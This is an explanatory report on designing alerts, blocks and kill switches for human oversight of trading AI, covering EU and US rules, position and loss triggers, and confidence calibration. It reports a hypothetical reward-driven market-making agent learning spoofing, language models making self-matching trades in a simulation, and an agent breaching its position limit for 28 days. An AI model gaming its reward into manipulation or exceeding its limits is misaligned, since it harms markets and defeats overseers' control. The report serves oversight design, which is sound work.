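# Alert Triggers for Human Oversight of Trading AI, and How to Manage Alert Fatigue

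## What alerts do in an automated trading system

Algorithmic trading is trading in which a computer program decides at least one feature of an order: whether to place it, when, at what price, in what size, or how to manage it once it is in the market. This reading of the definition in MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, comes from the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national supervisors. Trading still counts as algorithmic if a trader approves each order, because the program has chosen the price or the size. The definition excludes programs that only point out opportunities for a trader to act on by hand.

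A trading AI is a system in which a model whose rules are learned from data, instead of written by a programmer, determines or directly shapes whether, when, at what price or in what size to trade. It can make far more decisions in a day than a person can examine, so the firm gives an overseer the authority to intervene and uses software to select what the overseer looks at. The overseer may be the trader responsible for the system or an independent risk controller. The software measures conditions such as the size of a position or the model's confidence in a forecast. Each of these conditions is a trigger, and the value at which the software raises an alert is the threshold.

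An alert has no direct effect on the market. Its usefulness depends on what the overseer can still do when it arrives, which depends on how far the order has progressed.

### The path of one order

Suppose a trading AI decides to buy 40,000 shares at about €25 each, a purchase of €1 million. (These figures are invented.) The purchase passes through roughly the same stages as in a case study from *AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body for wholesale markets. The case study covers a firm that quotes currency prices, but the stages also apply to shares.

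First the system takes in market prices, the firm's own positions, and text such as news and analysts' reports. In the case study, a large language model turns the text into a signal about market mood. Language models are slow by trading standards, so the firm keeps their output several steps away from any order. A person can intervene at this stage by cutting off a bad data feed, but only if someone notices the problem.

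A second layer of models then turns the data into a decision. One model predicts the price, another compares the firm's positions with the risk it is willing to carry, and a third estimates what the trade will cost, including how far the firm's own buying will push up the price. The result is the signal to buy 40,000 shares. The overseer can switch the model off or limit the trades it can signal, but rarely sees a signal before the system acts on it. ESMA observes that signals from advanced AI reach the market "often directly with no human intervention".

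The order logic then decides how, where and when to trade. It treats the 40,000 shares as a parent order and splits them into smaller child orders, say 80 of 500 shares, worth €12,500 each. Pre-trade checks compare each child order with limits on price, size and position before it leaves the firm. This is the last point at which an intervention causes only a delay and perhaps a worse price.

A limit on child orders alone can miss an error in the parent order. If a fault multiplies the parent order by ten, the order logic produces 800 child orders, each indistinguishable from the original 80. All of them pass the limit, and the firm buys €10 million of shares. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply their limits to both parent and child orders and to check the running total. Checking the running total catches an execution algorithm that is stuck in a loop and keeps buying after it has bought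 enough.

Once a child order reaches the trading venue, it either waits or trades. An overseer can cancel it while it waits. After it trades, the firm owns the shares, and the overseer can only sell them at whatever price the market offers and stop further orders. The new position also becomes an input to the models' next decision, so an error that passes every check can distort later decisions.

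### Four controls

Firms have four controls along this path, and each covers a gap that the others leave.

A hard block stops an order that breaks a limit, and the trader cannot override it. ESMA does not count a control as a hard block if the trader or the trading desk can let the order through. Nor may the trader get around the block by splitting the order into smaller pieces or getting a third party's consent. The order can go through only if the limit is changed, which requires a thorough review first and the involvement of the risk management and compliance functions. A hard block is the only control that works when nobody is watching, and it works on every order at machine speed. However, it checks only whether an order breaks the limit, so a foolish order just below the limit goes through.

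A soft block has a lower threshold than a hard block and holds the order until the trader confirms or changes it. ESMA recommends requiring a deliberate action, such as retyping the order's details, because a trader can easily click through a warning without reading it. Only the soft block requires a person to judge an order before it reaches the market. If the firm in the example set its hard block at €5 million per parent order and its soft block at €2 million, an order for €3 million would wait for the trader's response. A strategy that relies on prices lasting a fraction of a second will miss its opportunity during that wait, and no trader can carefully confirm hundreds of orders an hour. Soft blocks therefore probably suit large parent orders better than streams of small ones.

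Real-time alerts do not stop anything by themselves, but a pattern across many orders, instruments or venues can trigger them even when each order looks normal on its own. ESMA lists several possible responses: suspending an algorithm in one instrument, in one market or for one client; withdrawing it entirely; cancelling orders; or leaving the market. ESMA also wants soft blocks to feed into the alerts, so that several blocks in a row prompt monitoring staff to look for unusual trading.

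FMSB describes a case that shows why this breadth matters. A market-making agent (a program that continuously offers to buy and sell) learns by reinforcement, trying actions and repeating those that earn a reward. If the reward is good execution, the agent might discover that its real orders trade more easily when it places large orders on the opposite side of the market and quickly cancels them. When a person does this on purpose, it is spoofing, a form of market manipulation. Each order could satisfy the limits on price and size, so only a control that checks the sequence of orders and cancellations would detect the problem. FMSB presents this as conceptually possible and reports no firm where it has happened.

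The kill switch cancels all of a system's open orders and stops it from sending more. Blocks only stop orders that have not yet been sent, whereas the kill switch also removes orders already waiting at a venue. The overseer can use it before anyone understands the fault. However, it leaves existing positions in place, so a firm that has bought one half of a hedged pair may be left without the other half. Someone also has to decide to use it, usually in response to an alert.

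### Terms for alerts that go wrong

Alerts can fail by firing too often or too seldom, and a handful of terms describe this precisely.

- A *false alarm* is an alert that fires when nothing needed the overseer's attention.
- A *miss* is a harmful event for which no alert fired, or whose alert nobody acted on.
- The *base rate* is the share of all decisions or time periods in which something is in fact wrong.
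- *Precision* is the share of alerts that point to something real: if 3 of a day's 20 alerts do, precision is 15%.
- *Alert fatigue* is the decline in attention and response that follows many alerts, above all false or repeated ones.

Firms can easily overlook the second kind of miss, in which the monitoring system raises an alert on time and logs it correctly, but the firm misses the event because the overseer has stopped reading alerts. False alarms use up the overseer's attention, so a lower threshold can cause this kind of miss even though it looks like the cautious choice.

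### What the law requires

The detailed EU rules are in RTS 6, a set of technical standards under MiFID II, formally Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589. Article 15 requires five pre-trade checks: price collars (bands outside which an order's price may not fall), maximum order values, maximum order volumes, limits on the number of messages a firm sends to the venue, and throttles on how often a strategy may repeat automatically. ESMA reads the article as requiring firms to implement these checks as hard blocks. Soft blocks are optional, though ESMA strongly recommends them.

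The UK text of Article 16, which covers alerts under the heading *Real-time monitoring*, requires a firm to monitor all algorithmic trading under its trading code, including its clients' trading, for signs of disorderly trading throughout the hours in which it sends orders. The trader in charge of the algorithm must do this monitoring, and so must either the risk management function or an independent risk control function. A third party may fill the second role if it does not report to the trader and can challenge the trader. ESMA gives the head of the trading desk and the IT department as examples of who would not qualify, because the former is too close to the traders and the latter lacks the power to challenge them.

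The monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of the event. It must also raise one whenever an algorithm triggers a venue's circuit breaker, which interrupts trading after a sharp price move. The firm must have a process for acting on an alert as soon as possible, including an orderly withdrawal from the market if necessary. It must also test its communication channels so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency.

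The law allows five seconds for an alert to appear. In that time, a system that sends 100 orders a second sends 500, and it sends more while the overseer reads the alert. An alert that only meets the legal minimum therefore cannot replace a hard block on a fast system. The deadline covers only the raising of the alert. Article 16 requires the human response "in a timely manner" but sets no time limit for it. It also doesn't set the value at which a position or an order becomes alarming, or mention model confidence. A firm could meet the five-second rule with thresholds so low that its overseers ignore the alerts.

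In the United States, the nearest equivalent is the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2010. It applies to broker-dealers that trade directly on an exchange or another trading system, or that let clients do so through them. Their controls must reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or whose price or size suggests a mistake. With narrow exceptions, the broker-dealer must manage these controls itself. Surveillance staff must receive reports of executed trades immediately. The rule mostly concerns blocking orders, and it has no counterpart to the five-second deadline or to the pairing of the trader with an independent monitor.

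The United Kingdom kept its own copy of RTS 6 when it left the EU, and that copy appears to remain in force in 2026, though the evidence is indirect. In August 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK markets regulator, reviewed controls at ten firms that trade with their own money and made no new rules. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys names RTS 6 and a chapter of the FCA's Handbook as the standards that firms had to meet, and Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* reports that compliance varied significantly. The wholesale markets pages of the FCA's *Regulatory Initiatives Grid* (2026), published in May, list no plan to replace RTS 6. The FCA has since proposed moving the related standards RTS 1 and RTS 7 into its Handbook and revoking RTS 8, and A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments*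 lists no change to RTS 6.

The best and most recent evidence that Regulation 2017/589 has not been replaced is an FCA consultation on transaction reporting, which opened on 2 October 2026 (Macfarlanes, *Investment management update*, 2026). National Law Review's *FCA Consults on Guidance and Transitional Provisions* describes one of its minor amendments as removing short-selling flags from the regulation's record-keeping requirements. The FCA would have little reason to make minor changes to a regulation it had already replaced.

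None of these rules was written for learned models, and ESMA notes that neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI. The EU's AI Act does, but it places its heaviest duties, including human oversight, on uses it classes as high-risk. ESMA's position is that AI-based algorithmic trading is not currently one of those uses, so for now the duty to have someone watching a trading AI comes from trading law. This could change, because the list of high-risk uses comes up for review every year. The Act may already require some disclosure when a trading system deals directly with natural persons.

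ESMA's briefing is non-binding, and national supervisors need not explain departing from it, but it is still a good guide to what they will ask. It came out of a coordinated inspection of pre-trade controls in 2024, which followed a flash crash in the Nordic markets in 2022. The inspection found that most firms had such controls, but that governance of them was uneven and not always robust.

### Where AI sits in current practice

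Where to place alerts depends on what the AI does in the system. The fullest recent account of this is a review by FMSB, a private-sector body led by the market. The review draws on discussions with FMSB's members and gives no count of firms or incidents. Those members would also bear the cost of new rules, so it is unsurprising that FMSB sees no clear need at present for a separate regulatory framework for AI. The review is more informative about how firms build these systems.

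According to FMSB, the most common use of AI in trading is as an input to a larger system. An execution algorithm might take its forecasts of price and volume from a learned model, then split and schedule the order by fixed rules. Fewer uses put AI in the system's logic, for instance to choose the venue for each order. FMSB finds no market-facing system that is fully autonomous. Price collars, size limits and position limits sit outside the AI, between the model's output and the market, so they cap the damage from a bad forecast even if no one understands the forecast.

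This is compatible with ESMA's remark about signals that reach the market without human intervention. Human supervision, in FMSB's sense, means that people set the limits, watch the results and can step in, not that they approve each trade. A system can be supervised all day without anyone looking at an individual order, and in that case what the overseer knows depends on which alerts have been chosen.

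FMSB and ESMA differ on explanation. FMSB expects practical limits on explaining how complex models work internally, and would have firms put more effort into monitoring the models' outputs. A firm may be unable to say which inputs drove a price forecast, but it can compare the forecast with the price that followed. ESMA says that trading algorithms should be explainable and holds firms responsible for explaining how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, so an EU firm that took FMSB's advice and gave up on explanation would have trouble justifying this to its supervisor.

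For the design of alerts, though, FMSB's argument seems right, because an overseer with seconds or minutes to act can use a measured output but can do very little with an account of a model's internals. However, a firm can score a forecast only once the forecast period ends. For a one-month forecast that takes a month, and the firm may hold the position throughout. Alerts therefore need triggers that change before the result is known, and the most direct of these is how much the system is buying and selling.

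## Alerts on unusual orders, positions and losses

A firm can measure its orders, positions and losses without knowing anything about the model behind them, so alerts on these figures work equally well whether the firm built the model or bought it from a vendor. A firm that buys its system still has to help set the limits, because ESMA holds it responsible for them and does not want it to rely fully on the vendor.

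The table lists seven triggers of this kind. Quantity means a number of shares or contracts.

| Trigger | Formula | Failure it catches | Usual false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order value and volume | Price × quantity; quantity alone | Typing error, wrong unit, multiplied order | A large order that someone intended |
| Share of average daily volume | Quantity ÷ mean daily volume over, say, 20 days | Order too big for its market | A day of unusually heavy trading |
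| Position as a share of its limit | Size of position ÷ limit | Build-up through many small orders | One half of a hedged pair |
| Speed of position growth | Change in position ÷ minutes elapsed | Runaway buying or selling | The start of a large planned order |
| Order and cancellation rates | Messages per second; cancellations ÷ accepted orders | Loops, faulty data, sham orders | A market maker updating its quotes in a fast market |
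| Record mismatch | Firm's position − venue's position | Lost message, duplicate order, unexpected close | Messages still in transit |
| Loss from the day's peak | Highest profit so far today − profit now | A strategy that has stopped working | A fall in the whole market |

### Order size

The simplest trigger compares one order with a maximum. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures and options trade association FIA, lists maximum order size first among its pre-trade controls, followed by maximum intraday position. RTS 6 requires both a maximum order value and a maximum order volume, and each can stop orders that the other would allow. A €1 million limit alone would allow an order for 1.9 million shares at €0.50 each, while a 50,000-share limit alone would allow a €50 million order for shares at €1,000 each. Having both also helps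 when someone types a value into the quantity field, as happened at Citigroup in 2022.

Neither limit accounts for how much the market can absorb. The SEC (2016) found that Merrill Lynch had disrupted markets on at least 15 occasions between late 2012 and mid-2014, and had set its limits too high to be effective. For one stock, the limit was 5 million shares per order, about 63 times the roughly 79,000 shares traded in a day. Other strategies had limits as high as 25 million shares, which Merrill cut to 50,000 after the investigation began. It agreed to pay a $12.5 million penalty.

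Dividing by average daily volume would have exposed the problem immediately, because the limit on that one stock was more than 6,000% of a day's trading. A threshold of 5% would have been 3,950 shares. However, an order for 5% of the day's volume may do no harm if the system spreads it over six hours, but a lot of harm if it all arrives at a quiet moment. For orders meant to trade immediately, the firm should also compare the order's size with the quantity available at the venue near the best price.

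Limits on the size of each order can also miss orders that are too large in total, as one of the Merrill incidents shows. On 17 May 2013 a trader worried that an order to sell 400,000 shares of Anadarko might not go through, and entered a new order for 150,000 without cancelling the old one. As Fortune (2016) reports, the price fell from more than $90 to one cent in less than a second, and no control raised a flag because the limit was 10 million shares. Even a limit of 500,000 shares would not have helped, because each order was below it and only their total of 550,000 was above it.

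### Child orders and running totals

Automated systems run into the same problem more often, because they split nearly all their trades into smaller orders. Suppose a trading AI creates a parent order for 50,000 shares, the order logic splits it into child orders of 5,000, and the firm rejects any child order above 10,000. If the venue's confirmations stop arriving, the order logic records no purchases and keeps sending child orders. If it sends twenty, they all pass because each is half the permitted size, and the firm buys 100,000 shares.

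The firm needs to compare the running total of child orders with the parent order. After ten child orders the total is 50,000 and the parent is complete. The eleventh would take it to 55,000, so the check rejects it. A limit on the parent order does not help here, because 50,000 was the right size. Knight Capital's system lacked a working check on the running total in 2012.

ESMA does not accept limits on child orders alone, and the three checks it expects deal with different errors:

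- The parent limit catches a decision to buy far too much.
- The child limit catches bad splitting, for instance when the order logic sends all 50,000 shares as one order.
- The cumulative check catches repetition.

The cumulative check works better if it counts each order from the moment it is sent and subtracts any unfilled part only after the venue confirms a cancellation. If the firm counted only completed trades, the check would fail in the example above, because the trade confirmations are missing. Counting every order sent, without subtracting cancellations, would raise false alarms whenever an algorithm cancels an order and replaces it at a new price. Six versions of one 5,000-share order, for example, would count as 30,000 shares. Counting orders when they are sent also fits RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which requires firms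 to include all orders sent to a venue in their pre-trade limits immediately.

The check should block the order as well as raise an alert. At one child order per second, the system would send orders for another 25,000 shares in the five seconds the law allows for an alert to appear.

A single soft block often means little, since the trader may simply have wanted an unusually large order. Several in a row are more informative, and ESMA wants them to trigger an alert to the monitoring staff. It also expects written procedures for repeated soft and hard blocks, with responses proportionate to the potential disruption. The alert is useful partly because it reaches an independent risk controller. A trader who has confirmed four warnings in ten minutes has probably got used to confirming them.

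ESMA does not specify how many blocked orders make a pattern. A firm might start with three from one strategy within ten minutes and group them by the limit they hit, because three blocks on price suggest bad market data, while three on size suggest a fault in the order logic. False alarms usually come from an outdated soft limit, which normal trading will trigger all day.

The throttles that RTS 6 requires are stricter than a soft block. After a preset number of repeated executions, the firm's system must disable the strategy until a designated staff member turns it back on.

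### Order rates and trades with oneself

Some faults raise the number of messages long before they change the position. A program that places and cancels the same order hundreds of times a second may end up with no position at all. A firm can measure this as messages per second, or as the share of accepted orders that the system later cancels. An alert based on the share needs a minimum number of orders, since one cancellation out of one order is 100%.

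Cancellation rates alone can't separate good behavior from bad, because even a legitimate market maker cancels most of its quotes: it has to replace them whenever the price moves. The firm therefore needs to look at how orders relate to each other.

In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) ran 1,680 simulated sessions with two of Anthropic's language models, 1,440 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The models had a legitimate task, either to buy 40 lots at low cost or to make a market while holding no more than 30 lots. Once a minute for twelve minutes, the simulator showed the model the current orders in the market, the model's own open orders and trades, and the reason any order was rejected. The model replied with new orders.

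The researchers' software raised an alert for any of four patterns. Three involve orders that the trader cancels after trading on the opposite side of the market, which is what an observer would see if the trader were spoofing. The fourth is a self-match, in which one account is both buyer and seller. This changes nobody's holdings but adds to reported volume, so it can mislead other traders.

Every alert in the study was a self-match in market making, where a model's new order traded against a quote it had left in the market. With no checks in place, Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 sessions, and in 2 of 30 when its instructions included a one-sentence reminder about conduct. Haiku did it in 3 of 240 sessions. These look like ordinary carelessness, because the model was shown its open orders and priced a new one without allowing for them.

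The researchers then added pre-trade checks that reject any order that would trade against another order from the same account. Alerts fell to zero because the detector flags only completed self-matches, which the checks prevent. The models had not necessarily improved. Sonnet still tried to trade with itself, and the checks rejected 16 of its orders for that reason. A firm that counts only alerts on completed trades would conclude that the problem had gone away. It should count rejections by cause and treat a run of them like a run of soft blocks.

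The checks also reduced Sonnet's legitimate trading. The amount it both bought and sold fell by 3.2 lots per session, or about 15%. Most of this drop probably came from a rule unrelated to the alerts, which limited how many price levels the model could quote at once. Of 89 rejected orders, 63 broke this limit and only 9 broke the cap on total size. Relaxing the limit while keeping the block on self-matches might recover much of the trading. This is untested, because Sonnet ran with either all of the checks or none.

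These frequencies should not be taken as estimates for real desks, because the simulated market had one instrument and one account under test, both models come from the same company, and 7% to 8% of the sessions contained a reply that the program could not read. In FIA's 2019 survey of market participants, traders already reported broad use of self-match prevention, along with maximum order sizes and limits on message rates.

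### Positions and how fast they grow

Order limits don't account for what the firm already owns. The basic measure of that is the position divided by its limit, which the firm should calculate both with and without open orders. A system that holds 70,000 shares against a limit of 100,000 has used 70% of it. If it also has open orders to buy 40,000 more, it could reach 110% within a second without sending a new order. The firm should base the alert on the higher figure.

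FIA's *Order Handling Risk Management Recommendations for Executing Brokers* (2019) advises brokers to set position limits for each product and client, to make them cumulative through the day, and to choose whether to include positions from the day before. A system that starts the day with 60,000 shares and buys 50,000 more has used 110% of a 100,000-share limit if the earlier position is included and 50% if it is not. FIA calls such limits "speed bumps" because a client may also trade through systems that the broker's checks do not cover. A firm that spreads one AI's trading over several brokers has to add up the positions itself.

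A position can take all day or two minutes to reach 70% of its limit, so the overseer also needs to know how fast it is growing. Dividing the remaining room by that speed gives the time left before the position reaches its limit. This is easier to act on than a percentage because the overseer can compare it directly with the time a response takes. If the system can buy 30,000 more shares and is buying 2,000 a minute, it will reach the limit in 15 minutes. At 20,000 a minute it will get there in 90 seconds, which is probably too little time for a person to read an alert, understand it and act. A large planned order will also trigger an alert based on time left, so the software should first check whether an approved parent order explains the growth.

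A breach can also last a long time without anyone losing money. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,627 closed positions from four AI agents that traded mostly cryptocurrencies between February and August 2026. The researchers work for Hygentra AI, which runs the agents, and about 82% of the positions were simulated against live prices. Each agent was allowed to hold at most five positions at a time, and the agents kept to this limit in 23 of 24 runs. In the other run, an agent reached seven positions and stayed above five for 28 days.

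That agent was the most profitable of the four, so an alert on losses would have been little help. Comparing the number of open positions with the limit of five would have revealed the breach on the first day. The breach lasted four weeks, which suggests that either nothing outside the model was enforcing the limit in that run or the control had failed without anyone noticing.

Counting positions is a crude measure of risk, though, since five small positions may carry less than one large one. About 89% of the study's records contain no position size, so nobody can use them to calculate the agents' exposure. For derivatives, RTS 6 requires limits on the largest long, short and overall positions, in units that suit the instrument.

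### When two records disagree

All the position triggers depend on the firm's own record being correct. If that record shows 40,000 shares against a limit of 50,000, the system appears to have used 80% of its limit. But if the venue's record shows 55,000, the system has already exceeded its limit and no position alert has fired.

RTS 6 requires firms to compare their trading logs with information from venues, brokers and clearing members, in real time where those parties supply it in real time. According to ESMA's *Algorithmic trading* (2017), a published answer to a question about this rule, the comparison is meant to find discrepancies early and to calculate exposure accurately enough that alerts arrive before the firm breaches its position and loss limits. Many firms already receive the necessary data through a drop copy, a duplicate feed of their orders and trades.

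The simplest formula subtracts one position from the other, but it misses errors that cancel out. If the firm's record is missing both a purchase and a sale of 5,000 shares, the positions still match. The software should also count the orders and trades that appear in only one record. Because messages take time to arrive, a busy system will show small mismatches almost constantly. Most of them won't trigger an alert if the software waits until a difference has lasted a second or two.

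The Hygentra study gives a rough idea of how often something other than the trading rules changes a position. Naja and colleagues found that 323 of the 2,627 exits (12.3%) did not come from the agent's own stop, target or trailing stop. (A stop closes a position at a set loss, a target closes it at a set profit, and a trailing stop is a stop that moves as the price improves.) Reconciliation jobs closed some of these positions after comparing records, events at the venue closed others, and the rest ended when someone terminated a run. The share ranged from 7% to 16% across agents.

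So an overseer who received alerts only when an agent applied its own rules would not hear about 12.3% of exits, or about one in eight. This is a serious gap, because an agent that mistakes a closed position for an open one may try to sell it again. The 12.3% is not an error rate, however, because it includes both planned exits at the end of a run and positions that had vanished from the venue, which need very different responses. Alerting on every such exit would have produced only about 1.6 alerts a day across the four agents, but if most were routine, the overseer would soon stop looking at them. The software should record the cause of each exit, send no alert for scheduled exits, and alert the overseer immediately when a position disappears without explanation.

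Such alerts could catch a fault like one that lasted from 13 to 25 August, when a configuration setting prevented the trading engine from carrying out stops and targets. Reconciliation jobs or corrections from venue records closed 30 positions instead. When the engine resumed, it recorded the overdue stops at the levels originally declared, so its log would have looked more orderly than the trading was. Comparing the log with the agents' rules might have found nothing wrong.

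Two other measurements probably would have revealed it. One is the share of exits made by reconciliation, which rose while the engine was not closing anything itself. The other is the number of exits made by stops. Stops accounted for 55% to 84% of each agent's exits over the whole period, so several days without any, while Bitcoin twice rose by about 7% in a day, should have looked strange. Firms tend to set alerts for unusually high activity, so they can miss a control that has stopped working, which usually shows up as unusually low activity.

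Profits would again have been a poor guide. One agent looked profitable only because a control broke. Its trades gained a total of 9.9 percentage points with the outage included and lost 4.7 points without it.

### Losses

A loss is the most obvious sign of trouble, but it usually comes late. Loss alerts also cover faults that no one thought to write a check for. For example, a system can send orders of sensible size at a sensible rate, stay within every position limit, and still lose money all morning by buying high and selling low.

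Measuring losses from the day's peak catches more than measuring them from the start of the day. Suppose a system is €80,000 ahead at eleven o'clock and €20,000 ahead at two. It has lost €60,000 in three hours, but a limit on daily losses will not fire because the system is still ahead for the day. The calculation should include fees and the unrealized gains and losses on open positions. If unrealized losses are left out, the loss on a bad position won't count until the system sells it.

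The peak also causes false alarms. If one wrong price makes the system look €200,000 richer for a second, the inflated value becomes the peak, and the return to the correct price looks like a sudden loss. Counting a new peak only after it has lasted a minute would prevent most of these alarms.

The more common false alarm comes from a fall in the whole market. Markets Media's *Keeping the Trader in Machine Learning* (2016) describes traders who set their blotter, the on-screen list of their positions and orders, to turn a row red when a stock falls by more than a chosen amount. Henri Waelbroeck, director of research at the trading software firm Portware, said that in a falling market "half of your blotter would be red". Each alert would be accurate, but the trader would learn from them only that the market was down. Waelbroeck's company sold tools meant to do better, so he had an interest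 in the complaint, but the problem is real and comes from measuring every stock against a fixed number.

### Fixed limits, past behavior and the market

A fixed limit is easy to explain, works on a system's first day and can't drift. It also stays where it is when conditions change, and Merrill's limits show how far it can end up from the market it is meant to protect. RTS 6 requires firms to adjust their market and credit risk limits for different price and liquidity levels. ESMA goes further and considers it good practice, where feasible, to measure the impact of the firm's own orders during the day and update the pre-trade limits accordingly. (Adjusting for volatility comes up again in the section on reducing alerts.)

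Alerts can also compare each measurement with the system's own history, usually with a z-score, which gives the distance from the average in standard deviations. Past errors distort both the average and the standard deviation, so they can hide new errors. Suppose that nine of a system's last ten orders were for 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7 thousand shares, and the tenth was a mistaken order for 100,000. The average is 14,700 and the standard deviation about 30,000. A new order for 40,000 shares then has a z-score of only 0.8, which looks normal.

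A robust z-score uses medians instead:

z = (new value − median) ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of past values from their median. The factor 1.4826 puts the result on the same scale as an ordinary z-score when the data follow a bell curve. In the example, the median is 5,000 and the MAD is 1,000, so the new order scores (40,000 − 5,000) ÷ 1,483, or about 24. The mistaken order has almost no effect on the result.

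In the robust version, the MAD is zero if more than half of a system's orders are exactly 500 shares, so the firm has to set a minimum MAD to avoid dividing by zero. Trading is also heavier near the open and the close, so a score at 9:05 should use data from past mornings, not past lunchtimes. The most serious problem is that the score misses slow change. If a system's positions grow by 1% a day, they double in about 70 days, but a median over the last 20 days rises with them. No single day looks unusual, so only a fixed limit will stop the growth.

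A firm can deal with Waelbroeck's red screen by comparing each stock's move with the market's. It estimates the stock's beta, which is how far the stock usually moves for each 1% move in the market, and subtracts the expected move from the actual one. Suppose the market falls by 4%, and two stocks that both have a beta of 1.1 fall by 4.6% and 7%. Both were expected to fall by 4.4%, so only the second needs attention, because it fell 2.6 percentage points more than expected and the first fell only 0.2 points more.

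Adjusting losses for market moves can hide a fault. A system that holds €10 million of shares with a beta of 1 loses €400,000 when the market falls by 4%, but its loss relative to the market is zero. If the firm meant the system to be hedged against market moves, the €10 million exposure is the fault. The firm should therefore keep a fixed limit on the money lost and use the market comparison to help the overseer find the cause.

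The measures are most useful together. Suppose the fixed limit for the earlier 40,000-share order is 50,000 shares, and the stock trades 2 million shares a day. The order is within the limit and is 2% of a day's volume, so it is unlikely to disturb the market, but it is eight times the system's usual order size. The overseer has time to check the model's inputs before doing anything drastic. If the stock traded only 100,000 shares a day, the same order would be 40% of the volume, and the overseer should hold it before looking for the reason.

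## Alerts on falling model confidence

Alerts on orders and positions react to what a trading AI is doing. An alert on falling model confidence could warn the overseer sooner, before the system decides to trade. Its usefulness depends on what the firm measures as confidence and how closely that measure is related to accuracy. Tests on financial data from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the relationship is often weak.

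### What firms measure as confidence

At least four quantities are called "model confidence". The most common is a forecast probability, such as a 58% chance that a stock will rise over the next hour. Many models produce one as their ordinary output. When a language model chooses between the words "up" and "down", the equivalent is the probability it assigns to each word.

A firm can also train several models and measure how much their forecasts disagree. Forecast returns of 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.4% have the same average as forecasts of −1.0%, 0.3% and 1.6%, but the second set gives much less reason to trade. However, models trained on the same history tend to make the same mistakes, so they can agree and still be wrong.

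A prediction interval is a range that should contain the result at a stated rate, for example a return between −1.8% and +2.4% in 95% of cases. A wider interval means less confidence. Intervals suit alerts well because the firm can convert them into money by multiplying them by the size of a position.

Finally, a language model can state its confidence when asked, for example as 85%. The model generates this number as text, so it may not match the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. Earlier work cited in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that the two often differ. Stated confidence also tends to be too high, and reinforcement learning can make this worse, according to research collected in *Position* (2026).

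Measures of model confidence don't always move together. When a market becomes volatile, the model's prediction interval widens, but its predicted probability of a price rise may stay at 58%. A rule such as "alert when confidence falls below 60%" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the measure.

### Testing whether confidence matches results

A model's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so about 70% of forecasts made with 70% confidence should prove correct. To test this, the firm groups past forecasts by confidence and counts how many in each group were correct. The table shows these counts for 1,000 invented forecasts of whether a stock would rise or fall.

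| Average confidence | Forecasts | Correct | Hit rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 400 | 212 | 53% | 2 |
| 65% | 300 | 168 | 56% | 9 |
| 75% | 200 | 118 | 59% | 16 |
| 85% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 25 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group. Here it is 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.2 × 16 + 0.1 × 25 = 9.2 points. The 2-point gap in the top row could easily be luck, since the hit rate of 400 forecasts has a standard error of about 2.5 points, but the 25-point gap is too large to be luck.

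This model has some skill, and its more confident forecasts are right more often, but it exaggerates the difference. The firm can correct this by replacing a stated confidence of 85% with 60%, 75% with 59% and so on. This brings the ECE close to zero without changing which forecasts rank as most confident.

A low ECE does not make confidence useful for alerts. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that always reports its average hit rate. If that rate is 55%, the model is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use its reported confidence to tell a good forecast from a bad one.

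*Ordinal Gates, Cardinal Bets* (Singh and Rezaeimanesh, 2026) tested whether language models could read headlines about Nasdaq-100 companies and predict whether each stock would rise or fall in the next session. Two small open models gave their chosen word an average probability of about 97%, but only 50% to 52% of their predictions were correct. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 53.8% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) was about 47 points. Singh and Rezaeimanesh then divided the models' internal scores by a constant fitted to 2021 data, and the ECE in 2022 and 2023 fell to 3 or 4 points. This brought the models' confidence close to their actual accuracy but did not improve their predictions.

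Correcting the models' probabilities can make an existing alert useless. A rule that fires below 60% would hardly ever have fired when the models reported 97%, but would fire on almost every forecast after the correction. A firm therefore has to set the threshold again whenever it replaces the model, changes how it asks for confidence, or corrects the probabilities.

Calibration matters even more if the system uses confidence to decide how much to trade. In a second experiment, Singh and Rezaeimanesh sized positions by the certainty that nine models stated in words. They used 2021 data to set each system's overall scale, aiming for the same risk in all of them. The worst system's volatility was then 2.3 to 2.8 times its target.

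A model with slight skill and too much confidence can also lose money steadily, as Ghosh and Devarakonda (2026), in *FinBench*, point out. Consider the forecasts at 75% in the table, and suppose each one is a bet that pays as much as it risks. A common rule for long-run growth, the Kelly rule, stakes twice the probability minus one, which is 50% of the firm's capital. At the true hit rate of 59%, that stake shrinks the capital by about 4.4% per bet over the long run. The correct stake of 18% would make it grow by 1.6%. (No sensible firm stakes half its capital on one trade, but the same error makes every position too large.)

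### Acting only above a cut-off

In selective prediction, the system acts on forecasts above a cut-off and either skips the rest or refers them to a person. A stricter cut-off should reduce the error rate among the forecasts it acts on, at the cost of handling fewer of them. The 1,000 forecasts above give these choices:

| Cut-off | Share the system handles | Forecasts referred | Error rate when it acts |
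|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 44.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 400 | 42.3% |
| 70% | 30% | 700 | 40.7% |
| 80% | 10% | 900 | 40.0% |

Referring 900 forecasts lowers the error rate by only about four points. Correcting the probabilities would not help, because the same 100 forecasts would still rank highest. The trade-off improves only if the model's probabilities better separate correct forecasts from wrong ones.

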